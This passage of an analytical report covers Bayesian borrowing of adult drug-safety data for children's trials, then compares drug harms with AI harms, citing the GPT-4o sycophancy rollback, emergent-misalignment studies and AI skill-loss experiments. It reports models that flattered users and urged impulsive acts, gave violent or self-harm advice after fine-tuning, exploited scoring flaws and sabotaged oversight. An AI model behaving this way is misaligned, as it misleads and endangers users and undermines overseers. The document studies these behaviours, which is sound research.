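With no borrowing, the estimate is 3 ÷ 62, or 4.8%. This is higher than the 3.3% observed because the uniform prior adds two imaginary children, one harmed and one unharmed. The table also gives the results if 7 children have the harm instead of 2. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of including the true risk if the prior is right.

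| Weight on each adult | Estimate if 2 of 60 children are harmed | Estimate if 7 of 60 children are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% (1% to 11%) | 12.9% (6% to 22%) |
| One-tenth | 3.7% (1% to 7%) | 6.8% (3% to 11%) |
| Full | 3.1% (2% to 4%) | 3.6% (3% to 5%) |

Borrowing works well when the children's results resemble the adults', because the estimates are close together and the interval becomes much narrower. With 7 cases, however, full borrowing hides a real excess. If children had the adult risk of 3%, a trial of 60 would produce 7 or more cases only about once in 500 trials. Yet the estimate with full weight is 3.6%, and its interval stops at about 5%. A regulator who saw only that result would be wrongly confident that the children's risk is close to the adults'.

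A weight such as one-tenth is easier to judge when converted into the range of risks the analyst considers likely before the trial begins. Giving these adults full weight means being 95% sure that the children's risk is between about 2% and 4%. Giving them one-tenth widens the range to between about 1% and 8%. An expert can compare these ranges with what is known about the mechanism. For example, children who convert codeine unusually fast or who have sleep apnoea could face a much higher risk than the average adult, so nobody should be sure that the children's risk is within about a third of the adult rate. Adult trials of vismodegib contain no information about fused growth plates, so the right weight for that harm is zero.

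An analyst can justify giving the adult data more weight if knowing that a harm is on-target narrows the plausible range of risks in children.

The size of the adult database matters as much as the fraction. At a weight of one-tenth, 1,000 adults count as 100 people, which is more than the 60 children but not so many that the children stop mattering. If there are 20,000 adults, the same weight counts them as 2,000 people, and almost nothing that happened to the 60 children would change the estimate, so a weight that looks cautious can amount to ignoring the children.

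### Reducing the weight when the results conflict

The power prior, used with a fixed weight, borrows the same amount whether or not the children's results resemble the adults'. A robust mixture prior is meant to fix this. The analyst combines two priors, one based on the adult data and one vague, and assigns a probability *m* to the adult-based one. After the trial, the analyst updates *m* according to how well each of them predicted the children's results:

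new *m* = *mA* ÷ (*mA* + (1 − *m*)*V*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed number of cases under the adult-based prior, and *V* is the probability under the vague prior. If the adult-based prior predicted the results badly, *m* falls and the estimate depends more on the children's data.

This example uses the same 1,000 adults at full weight, a uniform prior as the vague part, and a starting *m* of 50%. Under the uniform prior, every number of cases from 0 to 60 is equally likely, so *V* is always 1 in 61, or 1.6%. If 2 children have the harm, *A* is 26.5% and *m* rises to 94%. If 7 have it, *A* is 0.27% and *m* falls to 14%.

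| Children harmed, out of 60 | Rate observed in children | Probability of the adult-based prior after the trial | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 94% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 83% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 14% | 11.6% |

With 7 cases, the mixture gives nearly the same answer as the children's data alone, whereas full borrowing gave 3.6%. In the middle row, four cases in 60 is more than twice the adult rate, but the adult-based prior gains probability because four cases could easily occur by chance at a 3% risk. If the children's true risk were 6%, a trial of 60 would have between three and four cases on average, so the method would usually fail to adjust for a doubling of the risk.

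The choice of vague prior also has a large effect. Under the uniform prior, a 90% risk is as plausible as a 5% one. Because so much of its probability is on absurdly high risks, it predicts any small number of cases poorly, and the adult-based prior gets too much weight. If the analyst instead uses Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 10%, the same data with 4 cases give the adult-based prior a probability of 50% instead of 83%, and the estimated risk rises from 4.1% to 5.2%.

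The method works even less well for rare harms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adults had a serious reaction, and the risk in children is really five times as high, or 1 in 200. Among 60 children, there is a 74% chance of no cases at all. If there are none, a mixture that started with 50% of its probability on the adult-based prior would end with 98% on it. The children's results do not conflict with the adults', so the method does not reduce the borrowing. For a rare, severe harm, the safeguard would probably do nothing, and the analyst has to rely on knowledge of the mechanism or on monitoring after approval.

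### Ruling out a multiple of the adult rate

Gamalo and colleagues suggest asking how confident a regulator can be that the rate in children is below some multiple of the adult rate. This question is closer to the regulator's decision than an estimate of the rate alone.

The calculation is simple when no child has the harm. Starting from the uniform prior, the posterior for *n* children is Beta(1, *n* + 1), and the probability that the risk is below *x* is

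1 − (1 − *x*)^(*n* + 1)

If the adult rate is 1%, ruling out a doubling means showing that the children's rate is below 2%. For 80% confidence, 0.98^(*n* + 1) must be no more than 0.2, which requires 79 children.

| Confidence | Children needed to rule out a doubling, to 2% | Children needed to rule out a tripling, to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79 | 52 |
| 95% | 148 | 98 |

The preprint by Gamalo and colleagues gives 150 children, rather than 79, for ruling out a doubling with 80% confidence and no cases. That is close to 148, the number needed both for 95% confidence with no cases and for 80% confidence with one case, so they may have read the figure from the wrong curve on a graph. Their choice of prior does not explain the difference, because the alternative they suggest favours risks near zero, and with it even fewer than 79 children would be enough.

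They also put the chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-100 harm among 300 children at about 60%. The correct figure is 95%, in line with the rule of three, and 60% would be roughly right for 100 children. Both mistakes make paediatric trials look less informative than they are, so correcting them helps their argument for smaller safety databases.

Gamalo and colleagues give another example, for trials with a placebo group, that can't be right as written. They state that ruling out a doubling takes more than 200 participants and ruling out a tripling takes more than 250. But any result that rules out a doubling also rules out a tripling, so ruling out a tripling can't take more participants.

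The corrected numbers are still optimistic because they assume that no child in the trial has the harm. If the children's risk is 1%, the same as the adults', the chance that none of the 79 children has it is only 45%. A trial of that size would therefore fail to rule out a doubling more than half the time, even though the two groups have the same risk. A trial of 300 children could have up to three cases and still rule out a doubling with 80% confidence, and the chance of three or fewer cases is about 65%. A company that wants a good chance of passing has to plan for several hundred children or accept a weaker test, such as ruling out a tripling.

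Borrowing from adults to reduce the number can make the test circular, because the analyst assumes that children resemble adults and then concludes that they do. In the earlier example, with an adult rate of 3% and 7 cases among 60 children, the children's data alone give only a 3% probability that their risk is less than double the adult rate. With full borrowing, the probability is above 99.9%. Gamalo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by suggesting that analysts borrow if the groups do not seem to differ. But in a trial of 60 children, seeing no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

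Adult data can't help with growth, so researchers compare children in the trial with other children. Doctors can convert a child's height into a standard deviation score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average for that age and sex. If the drug has no effect on growth, the average score should stay the same, so researchers can assess how confident they are that it has not dropped by some meaningful amount.

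Gamalo and colleagues conclude that this is very hard. In their example, a trial of 50 children rules out a drop of 0.5 with 80% confidence only if the observed drop is at most 0.04. But that limit depends on how much the children's changes vary. If the changes had a standard deviation of 1, the limit would be 0.38. A limit of 0.04 implies a standard deviation of nearly 4, far more than one would expect from scores scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in the general population.

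The choice of threshold may be a bigger problem than the size of the trial. Adult heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres within each sex, so the 1.2 centimetres of adult height that children lost by taking budesonide was less than 0.2 standard deviations. A company could rule out a drop of 0.5 standard deviations with great confidence and still miss a loss of that size.

### What the FDA asks for

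The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) covers analyses of both effectiveness and safety. When some extrapolation to children is justified, the draft allows a company to build a prior from adult trials and use it to analyse a paediatric trial, but the company must first consider how relevant the adult information is. For extrapolating safety, the draft refers companies to E11A, which does not give a formula for weighting the adult data either.

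The FDA's examples are empagliflozin and linagliptin, two drugs for type 2 diabetes. Its reviewers noted that the disease progresses differently in children, but they judged the underlying biology similar enough to justify borrowing adult data. The borrowing was part of supportive analyses, so it was not the main basis for the FDA's decisions. The reviewers compared the disease in children and adults, which is the right comparison for judging whether a drug works. But a drug's harm may have little to do with the disease. To justify borrowing a rate of sedation, for instance, a company would need to compare how the drug acts on children's and adults' brains.

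The draft also describes hierarchical models, in which the amount of borrowing depends partly on the results. Each subgroup's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. Statisticians used such a model to compare the effects of the diabetes drug liraglutide in different parts of the world. A company could use one for infants, children and adolescents, which would stop a few chance cases among the infants from producing an alarming estimate. As with borrowing from adults, the danger is that if infants really are more vulnerable, the model will pull their estimate down towards that of the older children.

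A companion document, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), lists what a company should consider when deciding whether to use outside data and how much. Besides relevance, the list includes the quality of the data, the design of the studies they came from, and whether individual patient records are available. The FDA wants companies to choose and justify the prior before the trial starts. Otherwise, a company could try several weights and report the most reassuring result.

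The FDA also expects companies to work out beforehand, usually by simulation, how often their analysis would lead to the right conclusion. The invented example is simple enough to calculate exactly. As before, there are 60 children in the trial and 1,000 adults with a 3% rate. Suppose the company will add a special warning for children if their estimated risk is above 6%, twice the adult rate.

| How the analyst uses the adult data | Cases needed for a warning | Chance of a false alarm, if the children's risk is 3% | Chance of a warning if the children's risk is 9% |
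|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 | 27% | 92% |
| One-tenth weight | 6 | 1% | 46% |
| Equal mixture of full adult data and a uniform prior | 6 | 1% | 46% |
| Full weight | 33 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

If the adult data get full weight, more than half of the children would have to be harmed before the estimate passed 6%, so the trial would have almost no influence on the decision. Ignoring the adult data gives the best chance of detecting a tripled risk, but it also produces a false alarm in more than a quarter of trials where the risk is unchanged. The two intermediate methods nearly eliminate false alarms but miss the tripled risk slightly more than half the time.

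The best of these depends on how likely a tripled risk was beforehand and how bad it would be to miss one. Missing a mild harm that researchers can trace step by step in children, such as dry mouth from a bladder drug, may be acceptable if it avoids false alarms. For a severe harm with a disputed mechanism, such as suicidality with antidepressants, a company would have trouble defending giving the adult data even one-tenth weight.

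## Sorting AI harms into those of intended capabilities and incidental ones

AI systems have no molecular target, but developers build them to perform particular functions, which suggests a way to divide their harms. An intended-capability harm occurs when a system competently does what its developer built it to do. An incidental harm comes from behaviour outside the intended function, such as inventing a fact. This division is introduced here by analogy with drugs and is not an established classification.

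### A working test

A simple test is to ask whether the harm would still occur if the system performed its intended function perfectly. Suppose a pupil relies on a tutoring program for homework answers, stops working problems out and loses the skill. This is an intended-capability harm, because it would still occur if the program answered every question correctly, as the developer intended. Removing the program's errors might even make the harm worse, because a pupil has more reason to rely on a tutor that is never wrong.

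Suppose an AI medical assistant gives a made-up dose and a patient takes it. Any resulting harm is incidental, because a perfect assistant would have given the right dose. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, lists confident false statements as a source of "accidental harms" and gives taking the wrong medication as an example.

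A capable model that helps a criminal write malicious software is a less obvious case. The developer meant the model to program well, so the harm comes from an intended capability. The closest drug harm is the dry mouth that bladder drugs cause by acting on their intended receptor in the salivary glands as well as in the bladder. Unlike dry mouth, which can affect any patient, this harm arises only from the few users who are criminals and seek it out. How often it occurs depends heavily on who has access to the model and what limits the developer sets.

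All three answers depend on how the developer describes the function. If the tutor's function is to help pupils learn, a perfect tutor would not weaken their skills, so the harm counts as incidental. Similarly, if warfarin's function is only to prevent dangerous clots, a perfect version would never cause bleeding. Pharmacologists avoid this problem by defining on-target harms by the molecule the drug acts on, regardless of what the doctor hopes to achieve.

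The nearest AI equivalent of a drug's target is the system's intended function, described by its output and not by the results the developer hopes for. The developer should write this description before anyone looks at the harms. A tester can check whether an answer to a homework question is correct by reading it, but whether the pupil learns from it also depends on the pupil. Under this rule, a pupil's loss of skill from relying on correct answers is an intended-capability harm.

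The rule doesn't settle the case of the criminal, because a refusal is also an output that a developer can specify. If the developer has specified that its model should refuse to write malicious software, the model fails when it helps the criminal, and the harm is incidental. The same damage from the same software would count as harm from an intended capability if the developer had specified only that the model should program well, because the model would then have succeeded.

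### Was pleasing the user GPT-4o's function or a fault?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it tried to curb this behaviour by changing the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update.

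OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account is an early assessment of its own product and includes no experiment that isolates the cause.

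Pleasing the user was arguably part of the function. OpenAI rewarded the model for responses that users liked. Before the release, it also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because of the positive signals from users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". By this account, sycophancy is like bleeding from warfarin, an excess of an effect that the designers wanted.

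The argument for calling the episode a fault is that OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows the industry, called the episode "an AI personality bug".

The fault reading is stronger because OpenAI had written down beforehand that its models should not behave this way. By that standard, the harm was incidental. But the label helps little in predicting who else the model would harm. It is more useful to know that the model had probably learned to seek approval. A developer who knew this would worry about users who reward agreement, or who come to the chatbot for support when distressed. Similarly, terfenadine's effect on the heart is off-target but fairly predictable once researchers know the mechanism.

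In medicine, on-target harms have the advantage that evidence of a drug's benefit is also evidence that it has reached its target. The GPT-4o episode reverses this advantage, because users' approval looked like evidence that the update worked but may have been partly a sign of the harm itself. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so it had no sycophancy results to weigh against the favourable reactions.

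### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it does a particular task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

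Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect was not specific to code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, and correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

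Most of these experiments used artificial data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. They also trained a model on real coding tasks, where it learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

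The test clearly classifies the harms from Betley's model. Its trainers wanted flawed code, so damage from that code is an intended-capability harm, even though they wanted it only for an experiment. A model could write flawed code perfectly without recommending electrocution, so that harm is incidental. Domingues and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they measure emergent misalignment. If a model was trained to give bad medical advice, they count only its misbehaviour on other subjects. They also try to exclude answers that are bad because the model has become less capable.

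Looking inside the model may change the answer. One explanation for emergent misalignment is that training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character that the model already learned to imitate from its original training text. If the same character produces both the bad advice about cars and the suggestion to rob a bank, the suggestion resembles the bladder drug's effect on the salivary glands, because one mechanism acts in two places. The suggestion would then be on-target under the broad drug definition, although it is incidental under the working test.

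The disagreement arises because people make drugs and AI systems differently. A drug company usually picks a target molecule and then looks for a compound that acts on it. An AI developer picks the outputs it wants, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model until it produces them. Nobody chose the malicious character as a means of getting bad advice about cars. So for most AI harms, researchers have only an intended output to check, not an intended internal target.

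### What researchers can establish inside a model

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour, and some of their experiments resemble those pharmacologists use to identify a drug's target. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activity into about 2.1 million features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept. They compared the activity before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 features that had become more active. They then changed the strength of these features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

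One of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call a "toxic persona" feature, had the greatest influence. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment, just as it would be good evidence of a receptor's role in a harm if a drug that stimulates the receptor caused the harm and one that blocks it prevented the harm. But they measured misalignment with 44 questions on a range of subjects. To show that the broad harm and the narrow task share a mechanism, a researcher would also need to check whether weakening the feature stops the bad advice about cars.

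*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable features in four models whose weights are public. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the malicious character comes from the original training text.

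Pharmacologists also look for harms that several drugs with the same target share. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, made a similar comparison between three copies of a small model, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies.

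They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what those heads would have produced before fine-tuning. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
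| Dangerous sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the intervention did not simply break the model. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another, which restored much of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for bad answers. This is close to showing that three drugs act on the same target. However, the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. All three copies also came from the same original model, which makes a shared location less surprising. In the medical copy, more than half of the misalignment remained, so other components must contribute.

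Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment has such a stable cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the behaviour is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect was an artefact of the training responses' length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the same models. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples reversed misalignment in their model, and that result is worth checking for the same artefact.

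Models may become misaligned even without malicious training data. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual data. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, as were 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on crude toilet humour. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately flawed code. The theory that bad advice activates a bad character in the model does not easily explain misalignment after training on harmless data.

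In most studies, another AI model scores the answers. Domingues and colleagues note that the measured size of the effect can also shift with the choice of scoring model, questions and threshold. They tested eight models and 13 training datasets on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. They regard the cause as unresolved, with rival explanations based on a malicious character, the intent implied by the training data, and the training process itself.

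Interpretability researchers can now show that a particular component contributes to a particular harm in a particular model, which is roughly what a pharmacologist learns from an animal bred without a drug's target. The researchers can't yet list all the steps that lead to the harm, as Steel's method for comparing two populations requires. Some evidence suggests they may be able to predict where a harm will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

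Even a complete account of how the model works would explain only part of how many harms come about. The tutor's correct answer is easy to explain, but the loss of skill happens in the pupil. To find out whether an adult learner would also lose skill, a researcher would have to compare how the pupil and the adult use the answers.

### Who decides what is intended

Researchers can test a company's claim about a drug's target, as they did for statins and torcetrapib, but nobody can test an AI developer's claim about its intentions in the same way. The developer also has an incentive to describe an embarrassing harm as a fault. However, there may be a record of what the developer intended, and the European Union's AI Act specifies where to look for it.

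The European Commission's *Article 3*, the EU AI Act's list of definitions, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The definition also covers the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, the technical documentation and any promotional material. The provider still chooses the purpose, but must state it in documents that other people can read. A company that advertises its chatbot as a homework tutor would find it hard to argue later that tutoring was never the purpose.

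The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that providers must anticipate such misuse, so they cannot escape responsibility by describing the purpose narrowly. The definition also shows that the working test mixes the question of whether people used the system as intended with the question of whether it worked.

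| | The system works as intended | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Used for its intended purpose** | A tutor gives correct answers and a pupil loses skill | A medical assistant invents a dose |
| **Used for something else** | A programming model helps a criminal | A general writing tool invents a dose for someone who asks it for medical advice |

A new group of users might use the system for different things, or might use it for the same thing and suffer more from the same errors. It is useful to consider these possibilities separately, because a developer could study the change in use from records of what people ask, but would need to know much more about the users to estimate the effect of the errors.

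These definitions are already law, but many of the obligations that rely on them are not yet in force. The Act's general provisions have applied since February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The two definitions appear to be unchanged, because the regulation's changes to the list of definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, begin after them.

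The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and some uses in education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

The definition works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended function. The Act describes a general-purpose system as one that can "serve a variety of purposes", and a developer could list so many purposes that almost any competent behaviour would count as intended. The law deals with this partly by considering how others use the system. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant to screen job applications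 after Microsoft has forbidden that use. The company may have changed the system's purpose and so taken on the legal duties of a high-risk provider, perhaps without realising it.

The same approach makes harms easier to sort into the two categories. A company that builds a mathematics tutor on GPT-4o can say what the tutor is for, so the test can be applied to the tutor even though the purpose of GPT-4o itself is hard to state.

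Even then, the two kinds of harm can interact. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from a British programme that tests approaches to regulating AI medical devices, warns that users may check a system's output less carefully once they have found it consistently accurate. If an AI assistant invents a dose, which is an incidental harm, the patient is more likely to receive it when the assistant's usual accuracy has led the doctor to stop checking. Halving the error rate may therefore reduce the harm by less than half.

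### Earlier comparisons of drugs and AI

People have compared AI regulation with drug regulation for years, mostly to ask whether a regulator should approve AI systems before companies can sell them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects several examples. Andrew Tutt, in "An FDA for Algorithms", compared complex drugs to algorithms whose workings nobody can see, and suggested learning from the FDA's history. Groth, Nitzberg and Russell called for trials of algorithms like those for drugs. Thierer and Chilson objected that licensing would lead to technological stagnation. Carpenter and Ezell made the comparison in "An FDA for AI?", which *Certified Safe* (2024) cites in its case for considering an approval system for the most advanced models.

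The AI Now Institute calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor". It concludes that the FDA's approach suits particular applications best, because a regulator can check whether a specific product is safe and effective. It doubts that anyone could identify in advance all the possible harms of the general models on which those applications are built. The Ada Lovelace Institute also notes that medical devices are not general-purpose, but still recommends that regulators approve general models before release, with a further approval for some high-risk applications. Sorting harms by intended function fits the AI Now Institute's view better, because it requires a stated function.

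The AI Now Institute's study offers a partial answer to the objection that nobody knows how AI models work. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, people know little about AI mechanisms partly because developers face weak demands for evidence. That is plausible for facts developers could already collect, such as how their reward signals affect sycophancy, but regulators cannot produce a method for tracing every step inside a model just by demanding one.

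The study also distinguishes between the organisations that buy AI systems and the people they use them on. The person who takes a medicine also suffers its side effects, but when a recruiter uses an AI system to screen job applications, the applicants bear most of the harm. A developer that assessed such a system only with a new group of recruiters could miss a change in the applicants.

Other writers borrow narrower parts of drug regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses databases of suspected drug side effects as a model for monitoring deployed AI systems, where most incidents may be minor and a few severe. Reports of AI harms would probably be as incomplete as reports of drug side effects, but an AI company often knows how much people use its system, which would make it easier to estimate how often a harm occurs.

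A more basic difference is that a drug stays the same after approval. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a workshop report, considers the comparison with drugs useful but warns that updates, retraining and new settings can change an AI system. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each could have changed the system's existing harms or introduced ones that earlier users never experienced.

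*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests a remedy based on the rules for generic drugs, whose makers must show that their product is equivalent to the original. A company that modifies a model could have to show that the model still meets the same safety benchmarks. This would catch only changes that the benchmarks measure. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, had done well on most of the company's existing tests.

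## Whether harms of intended capabilities carry over between user groups

A developer that has measured an AI system's harms in adults may want to offer the system to teenagers. If the comparison with drugs holds, the adult results should be most useful for predicting harms from intended capabilities, such as losing a skill by relying on correct answers. The developer would still have to check the AI equivalents of the conditions that matter for a drug: how much, how, and for how long teenagers use the system; whether they are still developing the skill or relationship it affects; and whether they respond differently from adults to the same output.

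Loss of skill is a good harm to start with, because researchers have run randomised experiments on it with both school pupils and adults.

### Loss of skill in pupils and adults

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. The experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey, according to PsyPost, and covered four 90-minute maths sessions. One group used GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI.

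During practice, pupils with GPT Base got grades 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When the researchers then took the tutors away, the GPT Base pupils got grades 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. Bastani and colleagues think pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch.

This is an intended-capability harm under the working test, but part of the loss may have been incidental. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, points out that ChatGPT's false statements can also harm learning. A pupil who copied a wrong method from ChatGPT would have done worse in the exam because of the error.

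In a cleaner example with adults, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, the developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

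A third experiment had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let half the students use AI. In a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

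| | School pupils | Software developers | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 1,000 | 52 | 211 |
| AI system | A plain chatbot or a tutor that gave hints | A coding assistant | Any AI tool, usually ChatGPT |
| Sessions with AI | Four | One | One |
| Effect on later work without AI, in standard deviations | −0.19 with the chatbot, −0.01 with the tutor | −0.74 | +0.28 at once, +0.21 after a week |

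The developers' result would have correctly predicted that a plain chatbot would harm the pupils' learning, but it would have predicted the size of the harm poorly. The pupils' grades fell by 17% in relative terms, whereas the developers' scores fell by 17 percentage points, or about a quarter. Measured in standard deviations, the developers' loss was nearly four times as large. With only 52 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the developers' loss runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the pupils' loss is at its lower edge.

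An analyst who relied on the undergraduates would have predicted that the chatbot would help the pupils. The undergraduates would have been a reasonable choice of source population, because they are probably closer to the pupils in age than the developers are, and they were doing something more like schoolwork.

The difference between these studies may have little to do with age. The two groups of adults differ from each other more than either obviously differs from the pupils, and they used different systems for different tasks. At the Turkish school, changing the model's instructions removed nearly all of the loss among pupils of the same ages. A developer who applies a result from adults to children usually changes the product and the task as well, and any of these changes could alter the harm.

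Reducing a drug's on-target harm usually also reduces some of its benefit, but the designers of GPT Tutor reduced the harm and increased the benefit during practice. They did this by changing the intended output from answers to hints, which is closer to developing a new drug against a different target than to removing an impurity from the old one.

### How people use the system

Two people can each use an AI system for half an hour and learn very different amounts. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted 24 of these developers by how they used it.

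| How the developer used AI | Number of developers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

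The 12 developers in the first three rows, who let the AI do the thinking, averaged 33%. The 12 in the other rows averaged 69%, slightly above the 67% average for developers without AI, so on these figures all of the harm was in the first group.

This suggests using the pattern of use as an effect modifier in the transport formula and reweighting the developers' scores to match a new group. Contractor and Reyes provide the data to do this for their undergraduates. They classified the ChatGPT conversations of the students who used AI and found that 61% of these students worked with the AI (mainly by asking it to explain things), 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both.

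If only the 9% lose as much as the over-reliant developers did, the formula predicts an average score of about 66%, one point below the developers without AI. If the students who did both also lose that much, it predicts about 56%, a loss of 11 points. Adjusting for the pattern of use therefore brings the prediction closer to the truth, by reducing the predicted loss from 17 points to between 1 and 11, but it still predicts a loss when the undergraduates actually gained.

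The formula fails because the two groups seem to have responded differently to the same pattern. Developers who asked for explanations did about as well as developers without AI, but undergraduates who asked for them learned more than undergraduates without AI. As in the invented drug example, reweighting can't correct for this difference.

These figures also come from very small groups, and people chose how to use the AI, so the weaker programmers may have been more likely to hand over their work and would have scored badly anyway. Researchers can observe patterns of use only in people who have had access to the AI, just as they can measure a drug's concentration in the blood only in people who have taken it. A developer would need to give the system to some teenagers to find out how they use it, although a short study of their conversations might be enough.

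Even among students, estimates of how often people use AI to avoid doing the work themselves vary widely. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites survey evidence that 46% of college students in science and technology used AI as a shortcut to answers and 54% used it to support their own reasoning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, only 9% of those who used AI used it mainly to do the work for them. These students knew that a test was coming, that their performance would affect their pay and that proctors were in the room, so they had good reason to learn, perhaps more than a teenager doing homework late at night.

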